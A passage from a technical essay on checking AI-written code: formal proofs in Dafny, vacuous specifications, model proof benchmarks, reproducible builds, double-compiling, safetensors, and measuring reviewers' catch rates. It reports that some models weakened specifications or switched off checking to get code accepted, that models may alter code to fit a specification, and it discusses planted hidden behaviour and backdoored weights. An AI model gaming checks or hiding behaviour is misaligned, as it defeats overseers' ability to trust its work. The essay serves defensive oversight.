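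In Dafny and Verus, the author supplies hints and a solver completes the proof. The author sends no separate proof, so the reviewer runs the tool again on the same file and has to trust the solver, which is a large program. Lean requires a complete proof, often much longer than the code being verified, but a small core program checks every step.

People rarely rely on a model alone. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink et al., 2026) describes a workflow for turning a description of an algorithm into a verified program, using a model's help along with testing and human supervision.

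### A proof for the totals

Here is the central calculation of the expense program in Dafny, with amounts in whole cents:

```dafny
datatype Claim = Claim(employee: string, cents: int)

// The correct total for one employee over the first n claims
function Owed(claims: seq<Claim>, name: string, n: nat): int
  requires n <= |claims|
{
  if n == 0 then 0
  else Owed(claims, name, n - 1) +
       (if claims[n - 1].employee == name then claims[n - 1].cents else 0)
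}

method Total(claims: seq<Claim>, name: string) returns (total: int)
  ensures total == Owed(claims, name, |claims|)
{
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |claims|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |claims|
    invariant total == Owed(claims, name, i)
  {
    if claims[i].employee == name {
      total := total + claims[i].cents;
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The specification consists of `Owed`, which defines the correct total, and the `ensures` line, which is the postcondition. (`|claims|` is the number of claims.) The two `invariant` lines form a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that `total` is correct for the claims read so far.

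Dafny turns the method into formulas, and the solver looks for values that would make any of them false. The formulas amount to four checks:

- **Before the loop:** `total` is 0, which is correct for no claims.
- **During a pass:** if `total` is correct for the first *i* claims, it is correct for the first *i* + 1 after the pass, because the loop and `Owed` add the same amount under the same condition.
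- **After the loop:** *i* equals the number of claims, so the invariant now states exactly what the postcondition requires.
- **Finishing:** each pass leaves one claim fewer to read, so the loop must end.

These checks cover lists of every length, whereas symbolic execution needs a new path for each extra pass through the loop. If the assistant had written `total := claims[i].cents` by mistake, the second check would fail and Dafny would point to the invariant. If the assistant had left out the second invariant, Dafny would reject the program even though it is correct, because Dafny would have no information about `total` after the loop.

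The proof covers the list of claims but not the folder they came from. If the code that reads the folder includes last month's report, the list will contain an extra claim of 35.50 for Ana, and `Total` will return 71.00, which is correct for that list. To rule out this fault, the specification must state which files contain claims, and the proof must cover the code that reads them.

### Specifications that accept a wrong program

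Suppose the assistant also writes a specification for the whole report, which maps each employee to a total:

```dafny
method Report(claims: seq<Claim>) returns (report: map<string, int>)
  ensures forall name :: name in report ==>
            report[name] == Owed(claims, name, |claims|)
{
  report := map[];
}
```

This program always returns an empty report, and Dafny accepts it. The postcondition requires every total in the report to be correct, and an empty report contains no incorrect ones. A second postcondition fixes this by requiring a line for everyone who submitted a claim:

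```dafny
  ensures forall c :: c in claims ==> c.employee in report
```

The program could still add people who never submitted a claim, as long as it gave each of them a total of 0.00, which the employer may or may not mind.

A precondition can also make a proof worthless. If the precondition is impossible to meet, such as an amount being both positive and negative, every program satisfies the specification because there is no permitted input on which it could fail.

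A specification can also define the result exactly and leave out everything else the program does:

```dafny
method TotalAndShow(claims: seq<Claim>, name: string) returns (total: int)
  ensures total == Owed(claims, name, |claims|)
{
  print claims;
  total := Total(claims, name);
}
```

By default, Dafny accepts this method even though the method prints every employee's claims. Dafny has an option for tracking `print`, but for files and networks it is simpler to limit what the program can reach, for example through its types.

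Specifications often omit time and memory as well. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) had models write verified programs for competition problems, translated the programs into Python and ran the competition's own tests. Of 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, 38 passed and 89 exceeded the time or memory limit. Some of the slowness came from the translation. None failed by giving a wrong answer, which is good evidence that the proofs established what the specifications required.

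### How well models produce proofs

The largest comparison across languages is *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). *Vericoding* means generating a program and its proof from a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a loose description. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. For most of the tasks used in the experiments, nine models had five attempts each.

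| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The middle column is the relevant one for an employer with one assistant. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differ somewhat and models translated many of the specifications from one language to another.

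Some models tried to get their code accepted by weakening the specification or switching off part of the checking, so Bursuc and colleagues kept the specifications fixed and rejected files that bypassed the checker. An employer who requires proofs has to do the same.

In May 2026, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested the parts of the job separately on about a thousand competition problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of ten models:

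| Task | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Prove given code correct against a given specification | 13.8% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the code correct for all 1,007 problems in the benchmark's September version. Their tool translates the Rust code and its specification into Lean, and the model then writes the proofs. There were 1,325 theorems, and the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

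The jump from 13.8% to 100% exaggerates the progress. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each Verus proof, while Opus 5.5 could test any number of drafts in Lean and submit up to 40 versions. Serbanuta and colleagues also built the tool they were testing. But they ran older and newer models on the same ten theorems under the same conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting from medium up. Ten theorems is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

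Feedback from the verifier also helps. On Breen and colleagues' 250 competition problems, GPT-5.5 verified 11.6% in a single attempt. Their system, which returned Dafny's error messages to the model for up to 20 rounds, verified 56.4%, including 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

All of these tests used fairly short programs, and in most of them the model received a correct specification. For programs of this size, it is becoming reasonable for a reviewer to reject code that comes without a proof, because the assistant can usually supply one for a few dollars. The results don't show how well models would do with a large system whose parts depend on one another.

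### Empty and mistaken specifications

A proof may establish little when a model writes the specification too. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. On a standard set of Python problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved facts about those programs, such as that they always finish, which would answer question 3 but not question 4. The likely cause is the example in the system's instructions, which had no postcondition either.

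Their own system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from errors in the tests. On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 programs had valid proofs and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also had specifications that passed the benchmark's checks. Many of the rest may have been correct programs whose specifications would also have accepted incorrect programs.

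Another study, *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined 13,716 files in which models had written the specification. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a warning. The checks looked for empty specifications, tested each specification on examples, and compared it with a reference. Some warnings may be false alarms, because the comparison raises one whenever Verus fails to prove the two specifications agree. The tests on examples are more conclusive, and they alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted files.

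In one example, a function should return the shortest list in a collection. The model's specification required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still satisfy the specification.

People make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of 762 reference specifications as suspicious and, after reviewing them, judged 36 probably defective. While building VeriContest, Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions by running them on wrong outputs. One accepted −9 and −8 as positions in a list.

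Models make a different kind of mistake when they write a specification for code that is already wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) sorted the specifications that faulty programs satisfied into those that were too weak and those written by a model that the fault had misled. For GPT-5.4-mini, 17 were misled and 12 weak in one setting, and 21 and 13 in another. A model that derived a specification from the expense program might write "add the amounts in every `.csv` file", and Dafny could then prove the program correct even though it doubles Ana's total.

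It is therefore safer to write the specification from the clerk's request and finalize it before anyone writes the code. When a model adds a specification to existing code, the reviewer should also confirm that the code is unchanged, because *Spec-Harness* (2026) found that existing methods don't check whether the model has altered the code to fit the specification.

Some decisions go unnoticed until somebody writes them down. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), which calls for formal verification of AI-written code, gives a one-line example. Three leading models translated a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python, and all three wrote `n + 1`. If the input is the largest number the C type can hold, C does not define the result, whereas Python returns a larger number. Choosing the right Python translation requires knowing what the C programmer expected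 in that case.

The employer can test a specification much as Xie and colleagues did, by giving it right and wrong results. For Ana's two claims, the specification should accept a report of 35.50 and reject 71.00, an empty report, and a report with an invented employee. This takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of proofs, but it only covers the mistakes somebody thought to try.

### Where verified systems have failed

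In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run on several machines and have to keep shared data consistent) that had machine-checked proofs. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connected the proven part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

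The proofs had worked, but they relied on assumptions about the rest of the system that turned out to be false. The faulty code was mostly in a thin layer at the boundary, while most of the trusted base, such as the operating system, was not the source of the bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for that layer that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The expense program's known faults follow the same pattern. It reads its own old report, skips `MARCH.CSV` on Linux, accepts `NaN` as an amount and copies spreadsheet formulas into the report. These faults all occur where data enters or leaves the program, and none is a mistake in adding the amounts. A reviewer who receives a proof of `Total` should spend the time it saves on the code that reads the files and writes the report.

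The proofs by Serbanuta and colleagues are about Lean translations of the Rust programs, so the translator is part of the trusted base. They tested the translator by running 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 cases, and every output matched the original program's. The compiler is also part of the trusted base, because it translates the Rust code into the code that runs.

### How much a proof can promise

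Tegmark and Omohundro argued in a 2023 paper that testing can't show that problems are absent. They want to extend proof-carrying code to AI systems far more capable than people. Since checking a proof takes little skill, people could accept a program from a system whose reasoning they could not follow. They also propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the hardware's requirements.

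In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a broader framework called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides evidence, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The evidence may be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. In both cases, the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is.

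Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann claim more modestly that AI will make verification a routine part of programming. Kleppmann argued in 2025 that models would make proofs easy to produce, and that their hallucinations would do little harm because the checker rejects invalid proofs. He expected writing specifications to become the hard part. The results of 2026 support him on both points, at least for short programs.

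Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 to the more ambitious hopes for provable safety. He argued that proofs are about symbols, while the most worrying harms from AI happen in the physical world. Nobody has a model of a human body or a society that is precise enough to prove such harms impossible, and nobody could measure the current state of a body or a society in enough detail to use such a model.

This objection hardly affects the expense program, because claims, totals and files are already symbols, and `Owed` can define Ana's total without modeling Ana herself. The proof assumes that the computer and its file system work as documented, but people can test this assumption far more easily than a model of society.

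The objection is much stronger for a program that recommends drug doses. A proof can establish that the program never recommends more than the limit in a table. The limit's safety for a particular patient depends on the patient's body, so establishing it takes medical evidence.

Human intent is also hard to specify, and this does affect ordinary programs. Someone still has to decide what the employer wants in cases such as negative amounts. A policy for questions 1 to 3 is short, and the employer can write it once and apply it to every script, as Necula's consumer does. Question 4 takes more work because it needs a new specification for each kind of program, and someone who knows the accounts has to read it.

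## Making sure the reviewed code is the code that runs

A proof about `Total`, like a careful reading of the expense program, applies only to the source code. The clerk's computer runs that code together with an interpreter, a library and the day's settings, and any of these can differ from what the reviewer assumed.

The reviewer can record a *cryptographic hash* of the approved file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash, so a launcher that recalculates it before each run will catch any edit. But the hash covers only that one file. If the clerk keeps another script called `csv.py` in the same folder, Python will load that script instead of the standard module, because it searches the script's folder first. The command `python -I expenses.py march` prevents this by making Python skip that folder and ignore system settings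 that could make it load modules from elsewhere.

| Step | What can differ from the approved text | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | A package has changed since the review | Fixed versions and hashes, with a review of each update |
| Generated files | Someone edited a file that a tool had written | Generate the file again and compare |
| Compiling | The machine code doesn't match the source | Reproducible builds and double-compiling |
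| Packaging | The release contains other files than the source | Build the release from the reviewed source and compare |
| Configuration | A setting changes what the program does | Review the settings with the code |
| Running | The program downloads or composes new code | Forbid this, or confine the new code |

### Dependencies and packages

Suppose the next version of the expense program uses an outside package to read Excel files. If the installation instructions give only the package's name, each computer gets whichever version is newest on the day of installation. *Pinning* the package means recording its exact version and hash, so that the installer refuses anything else. The packages it depends on have to be pinned too.

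Pinning a package keeps its code the same but doesn't ensure that anyone has read it. At the Pvote review's pace, reading a package of 10,000 lines would take about a year, and every update would need reviewing too. The employer may do better to have the assistant write the few functions the program needs, or to limit what the package can access.

A code generator may turn a one-page description of a file format into thousands of lines of code, which reviewers are likely to skip. They can review the description instead, provided someone reruns the generator and confirms that it produces the same code.

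For a finished program, the equivalent check is to rebuild it. A build is *reproducible* if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can then build the program separately and compare hashes, so nobody has to trust the machine that made the official copy. Many builds fail this test for mundane reasons. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, lists as common causes the build time and the folder where the build ran, which end up in the finished file.

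Levsen, who works on reproducible builds for the Linux distribution Debian, describes a service that rebuilds every package Debian distributes, using Debian's record of the original build environment, and compares the result with the file that users download. On 9 May 2026, it could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in the next Debian version, and 512 source packages still failed. That weekend, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian must ship reproducible packages. Debian's software now blocks new packages that fail the test and existing packages that used to pass but now fail. Packages that were already failing can stay for now, and the release team can grant exceptions.

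A failure is not by itself a sign of tampering. But a package that someone had tampered with would be hard to tell apart from the other 511 failures, so getting the last few percent to match is worth the effort. A success shows only that the file matches its source. If the employer distributed the expense program this way, every copy would match its source and still double Ana's total.

The rebuild also has to start from the source that people reviewed. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in recent releases of xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. The released package differed from the source that reviewers could see, so even a perfect review of that source would have missed part of the release. A rebuild from the released package would have reproduced the backdoor. Rebuilding from the public source and comparing the result with the release would have shown a difference,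 but someone would still have had to work out whether it was harmless.

### Thompson's argument and double-compiling

Separate rebuilds all share the same weakness if everyone uses the same compiler. Compiler developers often use one version to compile the next. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a C compiler he had altered to add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and to add both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then remove the alterations from the compiler's source, and the altered compiler would put them back each time it was recompiled. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you from using untrusted ...".

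Reproducible builds don't help here, because the altered compiler reproduces itself exactly. Henry Spencer sketched the solution in a short message in 1998, and Wheeler developed and tested it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), first published in 2005. The method uses the suspect compiler, A, its published source, S, and a second compiler, T, preferably one that shares no history with A.

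1. Compile S with A and check that the result is identical to A. This shows that the build is repeatable, but an altered compiler can pass.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. The machine code in B will differ from that in A, because T translates in its own way. But if S really is the source of A, then B behaves like A.
3. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit. If they are identical, A matches its source.

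If two C compilers translate a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, the translations will differ but both will print 4. Step 2 relies on the same principle, except that the translated program is itself a compiler and its output is machine code. B and an untampered A follow the same instructions, so they must write the same file when they compile the same source. A takes no part in steps 2 and 3, so nothing hidden in A can get into C. If A contains anything that S doesn't account for, the comparison fails.

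(The steps assume that A's makers compiled it with a copy of itself. If they used a different compiler, step 2 starts from that compiler's source.)

T can be slow or even malicious, as long as it has no hidden behaviour that affects this compilation in the way A's would. It must interpret the language as S requires. The compiler that S describes must also produce the same output whenever it is given the same input.

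A mismatch can occur without tampering. When Wheeler used GCC, a large compiler, to check tcc, a small one, he had to resolve problems with certain 8-bit values and with long decimal constants. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), adds a formal proof of the method and demonstrations on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

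So Thompson's conclusion is too strong for compilers. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways. People still have to review S, because the check would pass even if S openly contained a backdoor. Wheeler points out that the same method can cover an operating system if all of its software is treated as A. Hardware is harder to check, as Thompson warned.

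The clerk's employer won't do any of this, and doesn't need to. Wheeler suggests that an organisation many people trust could carry out the check and publish the hashes. The check is relevant to the expense program because the Python interpreter that runs it was compiled, even though the program itself isn't compiled into machine code in advance.

### Build records and settings

Outsiders can't rebuild a program if its source is private, so a signed build record is the best alternative. The service that builds the program signs a statement containing the hash of the source, the build instructions and the hash of the finished file. Before running the file, the employer's computer verifies the signature and confirms that a reviewer approved that source. But the record is only as reliable as the service, because someone who broke into the service could sign a false record. An independent rebuild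 would expose the false record.

A change to the settings can invalidate an approval even if the code stays the same. The settings file for a restricted version of the expense program named its report `totals.txt`. If someone changes this to `totals.csv`, the program will count its own old reports again. The reviewer can approve the settings together with the code and record a hash of both. If the clerk needs to change the settings, the program can instead refuse any report name that ends in `.csv`.

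### Chrome's ban on remote code

A program can also fetch new code after the review. Browser extensions, which can often read and change the pages a person visits, could once run scripts from any website. Google's *Manifest V3*, which introduces Chrome's current extension rules, explains that Google ended this because it let unreviewed code run.

Under Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3*, a reader must be able to discern everything an extension does from the code its developer submitted. The extension may download images and other data, but no logic. It also may not contain an interpreter that runs complex commands from a server, even if the commands arrive as data. This clause is necessary because whether a file is code depends on what the program does with it. Google's reviewers may reject an extension because they can't determine what it does. Google had already stopped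 accepting obfuscated extensions in October 2018 (Chromium Blog, 2018).

According to Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations*, the store applies the ban to the compiled version of an extension, including its libraries. It made no exception when Google's own Firebase library broke the rule. Even code that never runs must be removed. This saves the reviewer a great deal of work, because it is much easier to show that code is absent than to show that it never runs.

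The rule has a few exceptions, such as code in a sandboxed frame that can't use the extension's powers. Extensions may also download settings that switch features on and off, provided the logic for every feature is in the package. A reviewer who runs the extension may see only one combination of these settings. The reviewer has all the code for these features, but still has to consider what it would do under settings that nobody has used yet.

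### From pickle to safetensors

Machine-learning models have gone through a similar change. A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and for years Python programmers saved them in the `pickle` format. A pickle file is a small program, and loading it runs its instructions, which can call almost any Python function.

Files in safetensors, a format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contain no instructions to run. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file as a simple header followed by raw numbers. In 2023 two consultants spent a week reviewing the software that reads these files, according to Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). They found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, as EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports, but they found some missing checks, which the developers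 added. EleutherAI, a research group that helped commission the review, cautions that nobody can prove the absence of flaws, and a one-week review could have missed some. But this one review applies to every safetensors file, because the same small piece of software handles them all, whereas each pickle file has to be reviewed separately.

Those verdicts are hard to get right. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a widely used scanner wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless pickle models, or 25.1%. Another approach is to let a pickle file call only functions on a fixed list. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models. In 15.4% of them, the standard list would have blocked at least one model. Some library developers have turned the restriction off so that their users' models will load.

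Pickle is still common among older models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, while Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures overstate the decline, because the earlier count included repositories of every age and identified pickle files by name alone. They still suggest that most new models no longer need the format.

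### What the weights decide

With safetensors, the employer knows that loading a model won't run code, but not what the model will answer. Suppose the employer lets a model decide which claims to pay:

```python
if model.score(claim) > 0.9:
    pay(claim)
```

These two lines are easy to follow, but a reviewer can't tell from them which claims will be paid. In ordinary code, the rule would be a set of conditions that a reviewer could read. A model's source code only describes how to multiply and add the weights, and the rule is spread across perhaps millions of them. If the model favours one employee, no line of the code will show it. When the model is updated, the diff may show only a different hash. Even studying the weights directly may not help, as the work on undetectable backdoors proved for some simple kinds of model.

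The reviewer can still confirm that the weights are the ones the employer tested, and can limit what a score can trigger. If the condition also requires `claim.cents <= 5000`, the model can't approve a claim above 50.00, whatever its weights. It could still approve a thousand false claims of 50.00 each, so a monthly limit would be sensible too.

If the program sends its claims to a model on another company's servers, the employer has no model file to hash. The provider could replace the model, and the approved program would start paying different claims even though the employer had changed nothing.

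### Programs that nobody has time to read

When the clerk asks an agent for the March totals, the agent may write a new expense program, run it and discard it within a few seconds. Nobody can read the program in that time, and a launcher has no approved version to check its hash against. Next month's program will probably be different. Any protection has to work automatically, before the program starts or while it runs.

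Before the program starts, a tool can check that it stays within a language subset, that its types limit what it can reach, as in TACIT and LACUNA, or that it comes with a valid proof. A language model can also review it, though the model's approval is weaker evidence. While the program runs, the operating system can deny it a network connection and a timer can stop it. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built for pickle files, works at both stages. It analyses a machine-learning library in advance to find which functions its models need, then blocks all others while a file loads. In their tests it stopped all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones.

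Such limits can settle questions 1 and 2 for the agent's program. A timer makes sure that the run ends, though perhaps without a report. Question 4 becomes easier because the employer now needs only a correct report for March, not a program that is right on every input. A short, reviewed checker can add up all the March claims and compare the result with the sum of the report's totals. This would catch Ana's doubled total, but not a program that swapped her total with Ben's. To catch that as well, the checker would have to total each employee's claims, and the employer could then use it instead of the agent's program.

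The launcher can hold back only some effects until a final check. The agent's program can write its report to a temporary folder, and the launcher can release the report once the checker accepts it. The launcher can't hold back an email or a payment this way unless the employer builds a mechanism for it. For example, the program could add payments to a queue, and a separate, reviewed program could check them before sending them.

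## Measuring a review and writing its verdict

Some protections around the expense program, such as a blocked network connection, work even if no one notices a fault. The rest of the review depends on a person or a model noticing what is wrong. When that reviewer reports no problems, the employer needs to know how often the reviewer finds problems that are there.

### Inserting known faults

*Bug seeding*, the method of the Pvote review, directly measures a reviewer's catch rate by putting known faults into programs and counting how many the reviewer finds. If a colleague inserts ten faults into copies of old office scripts and the reviewer finds six, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The reviewer will probably also find some faults that nobody inserted. If the reviewer finds nine of these, and the catch rate for such faults is also 60%, the original scripts had about 15 faults, and about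 six are still undiscovered.

A handful of inserted faults gives a very imprecise estimate of a review's catch rate. The Pvote reviewers found two of three, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99%.

| Faults inserted | Faults found | True catch rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9% to 99% |
| 30 | 20 | 47% to 83% |
| 300 | 200 | 61% to 72% |

Whoever runs the test also has to decide what counts as finding a fault. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes to large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, nearly all of which had accidentally introduced a security flaw, and gave them to eight AI reviewers without mentioning the flaws. Catch rates ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. In about two thirds of the misses, the reviewer had commented on a file that contained the flaw but described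 a different problem.

Counting every comment on the right file as a catch would have hidden those misses. In about three quarters of the reviews of repaired versions, it would also have credited the reviewers with finding a flaw that no longer existed. A fair test therefore requires the reviewer to explain the fault and includes some repaired programs as a control.

Inserted faults are often easier to find than real ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), which studied students working with deliberately faulty AI code, the inserted bugs were typically small, local edits. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of Chromium OS, found that reviewers are more likely to catch a flaw they can recognise from a few lines than one that requires understanding a larger part of the program. The eight AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested had the same weakness,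 catching 69.6% of the flaws that involved one file and 38.5% of those that involved five or more. A useful inserted fault for testing a reviewer of office scripts would resemble the re-read report, which involves two functions and shows up only on a second run.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two independent reviews of the same program can be used to estimate how many defects both missed, without inserting any faults. Say one reviewer finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the 10 defects on the second list are about half of the total. The total is then about 20. The two lists contain 16 different defects, which leaves about four unfound.

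If one reviewer finds *a* defects, another finds *b*, and *m* of these are found by both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Biologists developed this method, *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch. Researchers began applying it to software in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

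The estimate is unstable with numbers this small. If the reviewers had found only five defects in common, it would be 24, with seven unfound. With seven in common, it would be 17, with two unfound. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) therefore prefer an interval to a single number in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to find a defect the first one missed as one the first one found. If the reviewers compare notes, or if some defects are easier for everyone to find than others, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a version of the method that allows for defects that differ in difficulty. The estimate will be too high if the reviewers divide the work between them, because their lists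 will then overlap too little.

Two reviewers built on the same model break the assumption badly. Yang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in two set-ups, a general coding tool and a security-review plugin. One found 148 of the 265 flaws, the other found 126, and 117 of these were found by both. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 159 flaws. The two set-ups together found 157, so anyone relying on the formula would conclude that about two were left, when 108 were.

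Using models from different companies helps, but doesn't make their misses independent. The three reviewers with the highest catch rates ran on models from xAI, OpenAI and Z.ai. All three missed the same 27 flaws, whereas independent reviewers with the same catch rates would all have missed only three or four. All eight reviewers missed 23 flaws, whereas independent reviewers would be expected to all miss fewer than one. Yang and colleagues can't say how much of this overlap comes from shared training data and how much from flaws that are hard to find or scoring that is too strict.

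### What a clean review implies

Suppose 1% of programs contain a hidden behaviour, and a review catches 60% of those and raises no false alarms. Of 10,000 programs, 100 contain a hidden behaviour. The review catches 60 of them and passes the other 40, as well as the 9,900 programs that have none. So 40 of the 9,940 programs that pass, or 0.40%, contain a hidden behaviour. If the review catches only 10%, the figure is 90 of 9,990, or 0.90%.

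Before the review, the odds that a program is bad are 1 to 99. If the review catches a share *c* of bad programs, an approval multiplies those odds by 1 − *c*, so a catch rate of 60% multiplies them by 0.4. Reducing the share of bad programs from one in a hundred before review to one in ten thousand among approved programs would take a catch rate of about 99%.

If the catch rate is uncertain, so is the share of bad programs among those that pass. If the employer knows only that a reviewer found two of three inserted faults, that share could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.91%. An imperfect catch rate also makes it harder to judge the model that wrote the programs. When 1% of programs are bad, a perfect reviewer needs to review 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, but a reviewer who catches 60% of bad programs needs to review 498.

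The starting figure of 1% is an assumption. For ordinary bugs, a project with good records can measure its own rate. *RippleGUItester* (2026) found that 12.2% of 97,347 changes to Firefox introduced new bugs despite tests and code review, which it calls a conservative estimate. Nobody has a comparable figure for hidden behaviour in AI-written programs, because the cases that matter most remain undiscovered.

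A catch rate measured on accidental faults will probably be too high for planted ones. Accidental faults can occur anywhere in a program, whereas an author who plants a fault can choose one that reviewers are likely to miss. Collections of real flaws, like the one Yang and colleagues used, also contain only flaws that somebody found. An employer can ask a skilled colleague to hide faults, which is a harder test, but it measures only how well the reviewer does against that colleague. For planted faults, the employer should treat the catch rate as unknown and rely more on limits to what the program can reach, because those hold whatever the author intended.

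### When faults are rare

Reviewers may also do better in a test than at work because faults are more common in the test. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching images in a simulated baggage check missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of an airport-security game spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

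The effect seems to come mainly from a change in how people decide. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

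No published experiment appears to have tested this on people reviewing code. The effect could plausibly carry over, since serious hidden behaviour is rare and a reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless changes may come to expect the next one to be harmless. But it may not be as large. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift in experiments that told people after each answer whether they were right, and code reviewers seldom get such feedback. Code reviewers also spend much longer on each item than people looking at a single image do, and they usually find something to comment on.

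The closest evidence comes from an AI reviewer of financial briefs. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gave a Claude model 40 drafts with nine figures each, and 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it corrected every error. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure. Telling the model to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. The experiment was small, and it tested the effect of telling a model that errors are rare, not the effect of the model rarely encountering them. It still suggests leaving the author's good record out of an AI reviewer's instructions.

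Seeding faults might improve reviewers' detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. They found more of these when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and gave feedback on each. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that the researchers inserted more often. An employer who regularly inserts faults into reviewers' work should therefore vary them. Seeding is also no substitute for a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

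### A working order

The methods in a review depend on one another, so the order in which the employer uses them matters. For a new program, this order avoids most of the wasted work:

1. **Write down the questions and the specification before anyone writes code.** Reviewers who know what to look for find much more, and a specification written afterwards may copy the program's mistakes.
2. **Choose the weakest language that can do the job, and give the program only the files and connections it needs.** This decides how much is left to check, and the answers it provides can survive later rewrites.
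3. **Run the automated checks.** They cost little and can run again on every version, so people don't spend hours on code that is about to go back to the assistant.
4. **Have people read what remains, starting with the code behind the most dangerous effects.** The earlier steps should have left less to read, which helps because people review larger changes less effectively, as *Does Order Matter?* (2026) notes.
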